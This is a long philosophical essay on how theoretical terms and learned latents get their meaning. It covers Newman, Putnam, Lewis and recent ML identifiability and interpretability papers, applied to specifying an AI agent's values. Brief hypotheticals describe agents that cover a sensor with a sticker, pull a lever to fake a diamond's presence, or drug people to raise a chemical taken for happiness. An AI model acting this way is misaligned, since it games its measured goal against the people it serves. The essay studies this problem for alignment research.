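x₂ = 2√2 w₁ + √2 w₂

The new latents are also independent standard Gaussians, because the joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change. We could therefore explain the same readings with a boiler, w₁, that warms both rooms, and a draught, w₂, that carries heat from the left room to the right. In both models each reading has variance 10 and the two have covariance 6. More readings of the same kind cannot distinguish the models, and any other rotation would give another model that fits equally well.

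A utility placed on "the first latent" therefore has no settled object. In terms of the readings,

z₁ = (3x₁ − x₂)/8

w₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/(4√2)

An agent that wants the first latent to be high will count a warmer right-hand room as bad if it has learned the heater model, and as good if it has learned the boiler model. This conflict comes from the rival models, as it did with the infallible first sensor. The wheel doesn't cause it, because once we have chosen a model, the readings determine the latents exactly.

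Extra assumptions can rule out some of the competing models. Suppose each heater's output is spread evenly between two limits instead of following a bell curve. The possible pairs (z₁, z₂) then fill a square. After the rotation the square stands on one corner, so when w₁ is at its highest, w₂ must be 0. The rotated latents are no longer independent, which rules out the boiler model. We can still swap the two heaters or reverse the sign of either one.

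Varied data can help even with bell curves. If the left heater's variance rises to 4 at weekends, w₁ and w₂ have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 on those days, so they are not independent. But this counts against the boiler model only if we assume that heat leaks between the rooms in the same way all week. Otherwise we could keep two independent latents and explain the weekend readings by a change in the leak.

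### Sharks and turtles

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) uses this kind of variety without assuming that the map is linear. The data come with class labels, and each class involves some concepts and not others. In the paper's illustration, the class "shark" involves "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while "turtle" involves "ocean" and "shell". Background concepts such as lighting don't depend on the class. An unknown smooth function turns the concepts into an image, and it must be reversible, so that the image determines every concept.

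Zheng and colleagues' main condition is structural diversity. For each concept that depends on the class, there must be a group of classes in which exactly one has the concept, while the others between them have all the remaining concepts. The shark and the turtle alone don't meet this condition, because the data contain no sleek animal that isn't a predator. Zheng and colleagues also prove a weaker result that covers such cases. It shows that "predator" and "sleek", which only the shark has, can be separated from "ocean" and "shell", though not from each other. Adding a harmless, sleek ocean fish would meet the full condition for "predator".

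The theorem also requires the concepts to be independent of each other within a class, and the learned model to have no more links between classes and concepts than the true one. A further condition excludes linear Gaussian cases like the heaters. Under these conditions, any two models that fit the data equally well agree on the class-dependent concepts, except for their order and an invertible rescaling of each. The background concepts are determined only as a group, so a rotation among them is still possible. Separating them requires further assumptions about which parts of the image each one affects.

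The remaining relabelings matter for values because a rescaling can reverse a concept's scale, and an agent that wants longer sleeves needs to know which end of the scale means long. An agent that replaces one such model with another can work out the new order and scales by running both on the same images, but a designer who has written only "maximize the first concept" can't do this.

Zheng and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts. The learned concepts matched the true ones more closely when the data met their structural conditions. They then used five sets of real images, changing one learned concept at a time and looking at the result. For pullovers, the concepts with the largest variation seemed to be sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width. This is weaker evidence than the artificial data gave, because nobody knows the true concepts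 behind these images and the test shows only that the results make sense to people. Some concepts in photographs of faces stayed entangled. The theory allows for this, since comparing breeds of dog can't separate being furry from barking if every breed in the data does both.

The class labels serve as fixed terms here. The theorem applies only after someone has sorted the sharks from the turtles, so it gives no guarantee for an agent that has to find the classes itself.

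### Predicting the next word

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), usually without anyone labelling the concepts involved. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask whether this is enough to learn them. They assume that text comes from hidden concepts, each with a limited number of values, which may influence each other in any way. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the possible combinations of values, and let f(x) be the list of numbers with which the model represents the text x just before it predicts the next token. Their theorem is that

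f(x) ≈ A[log p(cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

The representation is approximately a linear transformation, A, of the logarithms of each combination's probability given the text so far, plus a constant, b.

The theorem assumes that the model's predictions are perfect and that the text, including the next token, almost determines the concepts. It also requires tokens whose weights in the model's last layer point in independent directions, and there must be one more of these tokens than the representation has dimensions. Two more conditions limit how much the concept probabilities may change from one of these tokens to another. Liu and colleagues regard these conditions as mild, but the conditions seem demanding for a model with thousands of dimensions, which would need thousands of tokens that all give nearly the same concept probabilities.

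The theorem leaves the linear transformation A undetermined. Rotations are linear transformations, so the theorem permits the same relabeling that confused the heaters with the boiler. A may also lose information. Twenty-seven yes-or-no concepts have about 134 million combinations, far more than the dimensions of any of these representations, so we can't undo A without assuming more.

The theorem doesn't single out the familiar concepts either. Suppose the concepts are "French" and "formal". We could replace "formal" with "French or formal, but not both". This only renames the four combinations, so their probabilities don't change, and the theorem holds for the new pair of concepts as well as the original.

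In the tests on real models, people chose the concepts. Liu and colleagues took 27 sets of contrasting examples that differ in one respect, such as gender, and computed the direction in which each contrast moves the representation. They also trained a linear classifier for each concept. In models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families, each classifier lined up much more with the direction for its own concept than with the others, as the theory predicts. This is probably a weak test, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway.

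Finding the concepts without labels is harder. Researchers often try this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal states from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. For each of the 27 concepts, Liu and colleagues looked for the dictionary feature that correlated best with the classifier's output. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect recovery, but the average stayed below 0.8 for all four kinds of autoencoder they tried.

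### Any algorithm in any network

An experiment could also distinguish the heater model from the boiler model. Suppose pressing a switch raises the left reading by 3 and the right reading by 1. In the heater model, the switch raises z₁ by one unit and leaves z₂ unchanged. In the boiler model, it raises w₁ by 0.71 and lowers w₂ by the same amount. If we assume the switch acts on a single latent, only the heater model fits.

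Researchers can set any number inside a neural network, so they can experiment on it far more freely than on a house. But they still have to decide which internal quantity counts as a single variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how much depends on that decision.

One of their tasks gives the network two pairs of items. The network has to answer "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm first works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, we look for the part of its internal state that holds the answer for the first pair. We then replace that part with its value from a run on a different input. If the final answer changes as the algorithm predicts across many inputs, we have evidence that we found the right variable.

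The variable may be spread over many neurons. Before the swap, researchers therefore apply an alignment map, which matches each state of a layer one to one with a state described in new coordinates. They swap one or more of the new coordinates and convert the result back. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any alignment map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under four further conditions:

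- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The idea is roughly that each input produces a different state, so the map can assign each state the value that the algorithm's variable has for the input that produced it. If a swap produces a combination of coordinates that no input produces, the map can send that combination to a state that leads to the output the algorithm requires.

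Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. With a flexible non-linear map, they matched the two-pair algorithm to an untrained network with random weights, and the swaps gave the predicted answer more than 80% of the time. They also used a language task in which a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. They matched a simple algorithm for this task almost perfectly to untrained Pythia models of every size they tried. The two smallest models never learned the task, even after full training, so the map must have supplied much of the computation.

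Sutter and colleagues carry an algorithm's variables over to a network's states in nearly the same way that Newman carried relations over to a collection of objects. As in Ketland's theorem, some terms are fixed (here, the inputs and outputs), and what comes between them can be chosen freely. Sutter and colleagues' result is surprising because it covers experiments as well as observations. But the experiments are described in the map's coordinates, so anyone free to choose the map can also choose what counts as changing one variable.

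*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument about rocks. It accepts that the contrived matches are genuine implementations, because they let someone control the network, but denies that they explain much. A good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs. If a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces by the two-pair algorithm, we expect the child to be able to compare arrows too. Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this reply. A map failed when they tested it on sentences with names that were not in its training data. But maps often worked on new examples with familiar names, so success on unseen data isn't enough unless the data differ from the training data in the right ways.

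### Restricting the map

If only linear maps are allowed, the result is much less trivial. In the four-item task, linear maps worked worse for the two-pair algorithm in the network's third layer than in earlier layers, which suggests that the information had changed form by then. This difference did not show up with non-linear maps. The largest Pythia model in the study began to learn the recipient task after about 3,000 training steps, and the linear map's success roughly tracked the model's own, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start of training.

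Linear maps therefore seem to reveal something about the network. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to draw this conclusion but say they can't justify it formally, and they note that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network itself. Restricting ourselves to linear maps will also make us miss any concept the network stores non-linearly. Liu and colleagues' theorem gives some reason to expect linear storage, but only just before the prediction and only under their assumptions. The restriction adds a claim that goes beyond the structure, as "causal proximity" was supposed to do for Newman's events, and we need some independent reason to believe that claim.

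### Do trained models agree?

One possible reason is that different networks end up with the same variables by themselves. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. In their best-known test, they used 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, and counted how many were the same. The overlap was larger for better language models.

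*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the claim by repeating the test with a much larger collection. In the original set, one vision model and one language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours, against about 1% by chance. Among 15 million items, they shared 0.8%. In a collection that large, a car's nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it might be the same make of car in another pose. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, still shared between 35% and 62%. If neighbours are instead defined as the nearest 1% of items, the agreement between vision and language models is stable as the collection grows. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organize the details differently. Among recent language models, higher scores on reasoning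 tests also no longer go with closer agreement with vision models.

Measures of similarity can also mislead. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that wider networks look more alike by chance, and that deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. They corrected for both by shuffling the pictures and captions and measuring how much similarity was left. After this, most of the convergence disappeared from measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, reply that agreement extends beyond nearest neighbours. They joined all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links, and found that better models agreed more about which items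 were linked. The models agreed much less about the lengths of the links.

Matching individual features would be more useful to someone who wants to locate a value in a model. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single sparse autoencoder on four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. In one check of 90 selected features, a single blind label fitted all four models for 88. They could also freeze the dictionary and attach a new model from another laboratory, with almost no loss compared with a dictionary made for that model alone.

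This is the best evidence so far that one description can serve several models, but it has limits. The training rewarded the models for choosing the same features and for rebuilding each other's states, so some of the agreement came from the training. The 90 features were also not typical. In a broader automatic test, a shared label was clear enough in only about 11% of cases, though autoencoders made for single models did no better. Above all, a feature that responds to the same text in two models may affect their outputs differently. Scores for how features respond to text and how they affect the output correlated at only about 0.5 between models. Ognev and colleagues write that their results "do not establish latent-level causal equivalence".

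Even perfect agreement between models might not show that they had found the real structure of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights had more similar representations than trained ones, and attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations are aligned but objects that they can't converge on reality, because reality isn't a representation. A defender could answer that they converge on an accurate description of reality, which is surely what Huh and colleagues meant.

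*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises a more serious objection, borrowed from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. He asked why a brain state that occurs when we see a dog should represent the dog, since the same state also occurs with a certain pattern of light on the eye, and sometimes when we see a horse in bad light. Even if two systems agree perfectly about when the state occurs, that doesn't settle which of these it represents. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state and what counts as success or failure for it.

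The box with twenty sensors has the same difficulty. Even if every model trained on the readings learned the same latent, that wouldn't settle whether the latent represents the diamond or the readings.

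## Does it help to admit only natural properties?

Most of the unwanted realizers so far have been arbitrary collections, such as the set whose only member is one neutron. David Lewis thought that words don't usually name such collections, however well the collections fit what we say. He used this idea in 1984 to answer Hilary Putnam, who had extended Newman's construction from single theories to the whole of language.

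### Putnam's argument

Putnam's *Models and Reality* (1980) begins with a puzzle about set theory that the logician Thoralf Skolem had discussed in 1922. Set theory implies that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, so no relation pairs them off. But if set theory has a model, it has one with no more members than there are whole numbers. The claim about real numbers is true in this small model because the relation that would pair the model's real numbers with the whole numbers exists only outside the model. The axioms therefore don't settle what "set" means, and Putnam argued that scientific words have the same problem.

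He imagined an ideal scientific theory, the one people would be most rational to accept if they had all the evidence. It is consistent and makes no false predictions. Realists hold that even this theory could be false, because the unobservable world might differ from its description.

Since the theory is consistent, it has a model. Putnam assumed that the theory has a name for every observable thing, and he replaced whatever those names stood for in the model with the real things. The new model matches all the observable facts and makes every sentence of the theory true. If only the evidence and the theory determine what our words mean, nothing rules out this interpretation. The ideal theory is then true, and the realist's doubt about it makes no sense.

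The unobservable part of such a model could consist of numbers. *Putnam's Paradox* (van Fraassen 1997) quotes a 1976 version of Putnam's argument, in which he matched the members of the model one to one with pieces of the world. As in Newman's argument, this requires only that the world has enough pieces. Putnam also noticed the connection with Ramsey sentences. He wrote that realists agree a theory can be false even if its Ramsey sentence is true, and he challenged them to explain how.

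If we hold only sensations fixed, even "cat" and "dog" become theoretical terms. Suppose there are as many cats as dogs. Let h exchange each cat with a different dog and leave everything else alone. Then reinterpret each predicate P as

h(P) = {h(x) : x ∈ P}

and treat names and relations in the same way. Since x has P exactly when h(x) has h(P), every sentence keeps its truth value. "Cat" now applies to dogs, and "purrs" applies to the dogs that we exchanged for purring cats, so "some cats purr" is still true.

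Putnam raised the same problem for psychologists who compare the brain to a computer with its own internal language. The program operates only on what is inside the computer, so it can't by itself determine which outside things the internal words apply to.

Putnam rejected the obvious reply that a word must have some further connection, perhaps a causal one, with what it names. He said this was "just adding more theory", because the sentence that states the connection contains the word "causes", which we can reinterpret along with the rest. The reply works only if what he called "metaphysical glue" already attaches "causes" to one definite relation. He concluded that understanding a language consists in knowing how to verify its sentences. On this view, the way we use our words leaves no further question about how to interpret them.

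### Lewis's answer

Lewis held that sharing certain properties, the natural ones, makes things really alike. The perfectly natural properties are the few fundamental ones that suffice to describe the world completely, and others are natural to a lesser degree. The usual example of an unnatural property is Nelson Goodman's "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before, say, 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it by then. Two grue things can therefore differ in colour.

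According to Lewis, a correct interpretation must make our sentences true and assign our predicates properties that are as natural as possible. Philosophers call this reference magnetism.

Putnam could object that "natural" is one more word to reinterpret. Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, explains why this misses the point, and the counter theory illustrates the explanation. Suppose we add to the theory that charge and containment are natural, and treat "natural" as another theoretical term. The Ramsey sentence becomes

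∃N ∃X ∃R [N(X) ∧ N(R) ∧ ∀c (Clicks(c) ↔ ∃y (X(y) ∧ R(y, c)))]

This achieves nothing. We can still let X be the set containing only the neutron and let R pair the neutron with each clicking counter, provided N applies to both. Lewis's proposal was different. He restricted what X and R may be in the first place:

∃X ∈ N₁ ∃R ∈ N₂ ∀c [Clicks(c) ↔ ∃y (X(y) ∧ R(y, c))]

Here N₁ contains only the properties that are in fact natural, and N₂ only the natural relations. In his reply, Putnam assumes that any interpretation that makes the right sentences true is correct. Lewis denied this.

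Lewis's answer is a good account of what makes a word refer to something. It is less helpful to a designer who wants a machine to find the right referent, because the designer has to tell the machine to prefer natural properties in terms the machine can apply, and those terms need interpreting too.

The machine might, for example, prefer properties with short definitions in its own vocabulary, but short definitions are a guide to naturalness only if the basic vocabulary is already natural. Suppose its basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where a thing is bleen if it is blue and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is green and nobody does. "Green" then needs a longer definition: grue if someone examines it before 2100, and bleen otherwise.

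### Natural realizers of the counter theory

The restriction removes the neutron, because neither the set containing only the neutron nor the list that pairs it with the clicking counters is natural. It also removes the set containing the charged particle and the Moon. Van Fraassen points out that Lewis's own account of theoretical terms needs a restriction like this. If any set can be a property, almost every scientific theory has several realizers, so by Lewis's rule its terms name nothing.

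The restricted Ramsey sentence goes beyond empirical adequacy, because it could be false even if the theory were right about everything observable. But some unwanted realizers are natural. If every charged particle that enters a counter is negative, then negative charge fits the role as well as charge does. A burst of electric current in the counter's circuit is another candidate. In the case of the loose wire and the flat battery, the counter theory is wrong about both counters, but the restricted Ramsey sentence may still be true, because there is a burst of current in the counter that clicks and none in the other.

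The results for values are similarly mixed. A preference for natural properties favours the diamond over the wheel, because "the wheel next door stopped at 'yes'" is a contrived way to classify boxes. But it may not favour the diamond over the rival latent that copies the first sensor. If a positive reading is a voltage in a wire, physicists can describe it at least as simply as they can describe a diamond. An agent that chose the more natural latent might then choose the voltage and cover the sensor with a sticker.

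A preference for natural properties doesn't help with symmetries either. The two ends of de Blanc's corridor are equally natural.

### Where to draw the line

Carnap had tried a restriction of this kind in *The Logical Structure of the World*, published in the same year as Newman's paper. He wanted to define all scientific concepts in terms of a single relation, remembered similarity between experiences, and then to replace that relation with a description of its structure. He saw that swapping the experiences with one another could produce a different relation with the same structure. He therefore admitted only "founded" relations, which correspond to some natural relation that people can experience and so exclude mere lists of pairs.

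Carnap suggested that "founded" might be a basic concept of logic. This is hard to accept, because we can't work out from logic alone which relations people can experience. The restriction also helps little with the unobservable world, since nobody experiences the relation between a particle and the counter it is in.

Newman considered admitting only "real" relations, and philosophers still disagree about whether a structural realist may do so. Psillos objects that knowing which relations are natural means knowing more than structure. Dewar (2017), in *Ramsey Equivalence*, is not convinced, but he argues that the restriction fails anyway. If a Ramsey sentence expressed a theory's structural content, two theories would have the same structural content exactly when their Ramsey sentences were logically equivalent. Dewar finds that this test gives the wrong results when the Ramsey sentences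 are restricted to natural properties.

One of his examples uses two theories that differ only in wording. Suppose that "neutral" just means "not charged". "Something is charged" and "something is not neutral" then make the same claim. Their Ramsey sentences are

∃X ∃x X(x)

∃X ∃x ¬X(x)

In a world where everything is charged and being charged is the only natural property, the first sentence is true because something has a natural property, but the second is false because nothing lacks one. The restriction therefore separates two theories that ought to count as equivalent.

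We could instead admit every property that we can define from the natural ones, so that being neutral counts if being charged does. But then theories that ought to differ come out equivalent. "All electrons are charged" has the Ramsey sentence

∃X ∃Y ∀x (X(x) → Y(x))

which is true in every world, since X and Y can be the same property. "Everything is either an electron or not an electron" also has a Ramsey sentence that is true in every world. The two Ramsey sentences are therefore equivalent, although only one of the original theories tells us anything.

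Admitting definable properties can also bring back the contrived sets. For example, "is charged or is a large rocky body that orbits the Earth" applies to charged particles and the Moon. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi, whom Dewar discusses, argued that if each thing in the world has a description that fits nothing else, we can define any set by joining such descriptions with "or". Some sets would remain undefinable only in a world with a symmetry.

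Dewar's argument is a serious problem for anyone who uses Ramsey sentences to say what two theories have in common, but less so for someone who wants to know what one word refers to. That person can treat naturalness as a matter of degree, as Lewis did, and choose charge over "charged or a large rocky body" because charge is more natural. But they then have to decide how much weight to give naturalness relative to fit.

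### Our own words and other people's

Van Fraassen thinks Lewis was trying to solve a problem that doesn't exist. Putnam proved that suitable interpretations exist, but we can't single one out without describing the things it assigns to our words. If we can describe those things, we can also tell whether the interpretation is right, because an interpretation of English is wrong unless it assigns cats to "cat". An English speaker can't coherently deny that "cat" applies to cats, even though the word could have come to mean something else.

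He also objects to Lewis's account of science. If physicists introduce "charged" with the original counter theory and later add the law about the delay between the clicks, the definition of "charged" changes with the theory, although nobody has introduced a new word. A small theory is also unlikely to have a unique realizer, so we have to decide how much background science to include, and each choice gives a different definition.

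Someone learning a foreign language does face a real question about what its words refer to. Van Fraassen imagines a Dutch speaker, Piet, who wonders whether the English word "cat" is a word for *katten* and has to investigate. Van Fraassen says Putnam's argument does apply to anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language, and he finds it unsurprising that they can't find a unique translation.

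This distinction applies to the box. The agent with the diamond variable uses its own model and never confuses the diamond with the wheel. A designer who has to find "diamond" in a machine's learned model is in the anthropologists' position, and so is a machine that has to work out what a person values. Van Fraassen's argument gives neither of them a way to choose an interpretation, so naturalness might still be useful to them.

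### Diamonds, jade and happiness

Diamond is one of the easier cases because all diamonds have the same crystal structure, which explains much of how they behave and which physicists can describe briefly. Jade is harder because the word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The set of all pieces of jadeite is more natural than the set of all pieces of jade, but many people who want jade would be happy with either mineral. Lewis could reply that fit matters as well as naturalness, and that jadeite fits the use of "jade" badly because people also call nephrite jade.

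Giving naturalness too much weight could do harm. Suppose the level of some chemical in the brain had matched people's reports of happiness in nearly every case so far. That level would probably be a much more natural property than happiness, which seems to involve many kinds of feeling and judgment. A helper that gave naturalness enough weight would take "happiness" to name the chemical level, and might try to raise that level with drugs.

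There may be no natural candidate for friendship. Friends usually like each other, help each other and share a history, but it is unclear how much of each is necessary. Many slightly different relations fit what people say about friendship, and none seems much more natural than the others. The same is probably true of fairness.

### Moral properties as magnets

Some philosophers think the basic moral properties are especially natural. Mark van Roojen suggested such a view in 2006, and Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson developed one in 2016 in response to Moral Twin Earth. On such a view, two communities might apply "right" to different acts but still name the same property, if one property fits both uses reasonably well and is much more natural than its rivals. They would then really disagree, and at least one community would be making mistakes.

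Admitting only natural properties would remove many of the realizers of folk morality, such as those that leave one forgotten killing out of the set of wrong acts. But if rightness is natural, wrongness presumably is too, so the restriction doesn't by itself rule out the reading that swaps the two in a theory of purely moral clauses.

Sider doubts that naturalness can settle the main disputes in ethics. Suppose "right" on Earth names producing the most happiness, while "right" on the other planet names obeying Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative (roughly, acting only on principles that one could want everyone to follow). He thinks these two properties are probably equally natural. If so, naturalness gives us no reason to say that both communities refer to the same property.

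Another difficulty is that rightness may be very unnatural on Lewis's scale, because its definition in terms of mass and charge would be immensely long. One could instead measure naturalness relative to a subject, so that a property might be natural for ethics but not for physics. Sider considers this a promising reply to what he regards as a powerful objection by Robert Williams. But we would then have to explain why ethics has the natural properties it has, and that explanation may depend on the answers to the moral questions we wanted to settle.

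Timothy Williamson has similarly suggested that when two communities have different values, the moral predicates of one may be more natural than those of the other. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) accepts this, but objects that the underlying problem concerns action, not truth or reference. People who learned that their word "right" was less natural than their neighbours' could still ask whether to change what they do.

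### Does an agent have a reason to care?

Dasgupta raises a more general version of this challenge in *Realism and the Absence of Value*. He argues that people who believe in natural properties have no good explanation of why we should prefer them. He suggests returning to something like Goodman's view that the world has no built-in categories and people impose their own.

Sider presents the challenge with invented words. Properties like grue and bleen are "shmatural", and a word "shmefers" to a shmatural property as our words refer to natural ones. Lewis could say that naturalness is simply part of what reference is, but this wouldn't explain why reference is more important than shmeference, because shmaturalness is just as much a part of what shmeference is.

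Sider agrees that it isn't enough to build a preference for natural properties into the meaning of a word. We could define "should" so that scientists should look for simple laws about natural properties, but others could define it to favor simple laws about shmatural ones. Our preference would then seem as arbitrary as a rule about which drinks count as martinis. There may be a correct answer about whether a drink made with apple liqueur is a martini, but English speakers could easily have used the word differently.

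Not every alternative meaning makes a question arbitrary in this way. Suppose there is exactly one atom of lithium on Mars, and let "lithium-minus" apply to all lithium except that atom. "There is lithium on Mars" would be false if "lithium" meant lithium-minus, but it is surely still an objective truth. According to Sider, this is because lithium-minus is much less natural than lithium. On his view, an alternative meaning threatens objectivity only if it could play the same role in our language and is at least as natural as the actual meaning. The shmatural meaning of "should" doesn't threaten objectivity, because it is much less natural than ours.

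An obvious objection is that this defense of naturalness relies on naturalness. Sider accepts that it won't convince Dasgupta, and aims only to show that a realist can reasonably remain unconvinced by Dasgupta's challenge. This may be enough for a realist, but an agent that doesn't already care about naturalness can accept everything Sider says about objectivity and still have no reason to change its goals.

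Natural properties help an agent to make predictions. Sider favours the explanation that our world contains many simple regularities in natural terms, which makes it sensible to look for them. Someone who concluded from past emeralds that all emeralds are grue would expect the ones that nobody examines before 2100 to be blue. The usefulness of natural properties for prediction gives an agent a reason to include them in its predictive model, but not to value them. An agent could want green stones until 2100 and blue ones afterwards, but it would still plan best by thinking in terms of green and blue. Many human values aren't directed at natural kinds either. Parents care especially about their own children and have no reason to care about a more natural group of children instead.

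Naturalness is more useful as evidence of what other people mean. A child who has met a few dogs applies "dog" to other dogs, not to a mixture of dogs and teapots that fits the examples equally well. When a helper has little other evidence, it can expect people's words to refer to natural categories. But if someone says they would be just as happy with nephrite as with jadeite, the helper should believe them, even though the two are different minerals.

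## Does it help to require causal relations, or relations we can point to?

Someone who had never heard of natural properties would still reject the wheel as a candidate for "diamond". Putting a diamond in the box makes the sensors read positive, but turning the wheel to "yes" doesn't affect them. A list of probabilities leaves out this difference, and so does an ordinary Ramsey sentence, which requires only that certain things in fact go together.

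### Adding laws of nature

Melia and Saatsi (2006), in *Ramseyfication and theoretical content*, proposed that a Ramsey sentence should also contain claims about how properties depend on one another. Smithson (2017), in *Newman’s Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, explains the idea with their example, a theory on which a thing has a certain unobservable property exactly when it has a certain observable one, I. The Ramsey sentence is

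∃X ∀x (X(x) ↔ I(x))

which is trivially true, because X can be the set of things that have I. Melia and Saatsi insert "it is physically necessary that", written here as □:

∃X □∀x (X(x) ↔ I(x))

Now X has to match I in every situation that the laws of nature allow. Suppose I is the property of clicking, and only the left counter clicks. The set containing only the left counter matches I as things are. But if the right counter had clicked instead, that set would still have contained only the left one, because a set can't change its members. So X must be something that could have applied to other things.

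The same amendment removes the neutron from the counter theory. The list that paired the neutron with the clicking counters would have been wrong if other counters had clicked. But we can contrive something better than a list. Let X be the property of being unobservable, and let R hold between a thing and a counter whenever the counter clicks, whatever the thing is. In every situation that contains at least one unobservable thing, a counter clicks exactly when something with X bears R to it. (In Melia and Saatsi's own example it is simpler still, since X can be I itself.)

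This trick works for any theory if X may be any rule that assigns a set to each possible situation. Suppose the original Ramsey sentence is physically necessary, meaning that it is true in every situation the laws allow. Each of these situations then contains a suitable set, and a rule that assigns each situation such a set satisfies the amended sentence. The converse is obvious, so the amended sentence is true exactly when the original is physically necessary. By Ketland's theorem, the amended sentence therefore means roughly that, in every situation the laws allow, the theory would be right about everything observable and there would be enough unobservable things.

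That is more than a constructive empiricist has to believe, since empirical adequacy doesn't cover clicks that might have happened but didn't. But the extra content is about counters, not particles. To learn more about particles, we would have to limit which rules count as properties. Melia and Saatsi rejected a limit to natural properties, because some properties that scientists once considered natural, such as being green or hot, turned out to be mixtures of several properties.

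Smithson has a different objection, that scientists often discard claims about necessity when theories change. Newton's law of gravitation survives in general relativity as a good approximation for most bodies, and structural realists count this in their favour. But physicists once thought the law held for any two bodies, and it fails for extremely massive ones, so it was never physically necessary. A similar problem arises for weaker operators. Fresnel's equations aren't necessary even within what we can observe, because they fail for very intense light. Physicists also used to think that a measurement on one particle could not depend on a measurement on a distant one, and gave this up because of quantum entanglement.

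He also asks how a structural realist could choose the right operator. A law of nature connects an electron's spin with the force on it in a magnetic field, but the connection between being water and being H₂O seems stricter than a law of nature. Someone who had only the Ramsey sentences could not tell which connection was which. They would have to look at what the original theories claim about spin and water, and structural realists have decided not to rely on that content.

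This second difficulty is serious for structural realists but not for someone defining a word. Lewis counted causal words among his fixed terms, and an agent can do the same if its model represents what would happen in cases that never arise. Any model used for planning does this, at least for the agent's own actions. The difficulty about changes of theory does carry over to agents. If "diamond" names whatever obeys a certain exact law, and the agent's next model treats that law as an approximation, then nothing plays the role any more.

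### Explaining successful predictions

Smithson's own proposal starts from the structural realists' reason for believing in unobservable structure. Fresnel's theory correctly predicted a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small disc, and structural realists think this would be a miracle if nothing unobservable had the structure the theory describes. So besides believing that the relations have a certain pattern, they believe that this no-miracles argument supports the relations' existence. The argument doesn't support the existence of a relation that is just a list of pairs someone has made up.

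Smithson accordingly adds a clause to each law in the Ramsey sentence. In his example from Mendel's genetics, the law becomes roughly that there is a property such that any pea plant with a gene that has it is tall, and that the no-miracles argument gives direct evidence of this. Smithson keeps the words "gives direct evidence" fixed. If he replaced them with a variable too, some set of facts would always satisfy the clause.

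He needs the word "direct" because a theory's success is also evidence about the number of unobservable things. Given enough things, some relation among them is certain to have the right pattern, so in a sense the argument supports the contrived relations too. Smithson replies that we infer the number from the pattern, just as we know there are eight planets because we know how they are arranged.

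This is a fair reply, but the proposal relies mostly on the idea of causal explanation. Smithson writes that success would be a miracle unless relations with the right structure *causally explained* what we observe. If we understand causal explanation well enough to apply it to unobservable things, we could put it in the Ramsey sentence and leave out the argument about miracles. Many people also reject that argument. Van Fraassen, for example, holds that current theories are successful because scientists have dropped the unsuccessful ones.

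An agent could take "diamond" to name whatever explains the agreement between its two sensors. This rules out the wheel, which explains nothing about the readings. But several things may explain the agreement. Suppose a machine puts a diamond in the box exactly when a lever is down. The lever's position also explains why the sensors agree, and it has the same statistical relations to the readings as the diamond. An agent that valued the lever's position would pull the lever and not mind if someone then removed the diamond.

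### A rock that runs every program

Putnam's 1988 argument about automata depends on ignoring what would have happened in other circumstances. To match a rock with an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, he sorted the rock's total states into seven groups, one for each minute from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock counts as in A whenever its total state is in the first, third, fifth or seventh group, and in B whenever it is in one of the other three.

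In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers replied that a system implements an automaton only if it *would* pass from each state to the next, however it got into the first. The rock doesn't meet this condition. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a total state that belongs to none of the seven groups. And if the automaton has states that don't come up in those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

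Chalmers then showed that his condition is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose the rock contains a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and the dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. We can label each combination of clock state and dial setting with a state of the automaton, using new dial settings for automaton states that haven't come up yet. The rock would then make the right transition from every state. Chalmers thinks most physical systems contain something that can serve as a clock and a dial.

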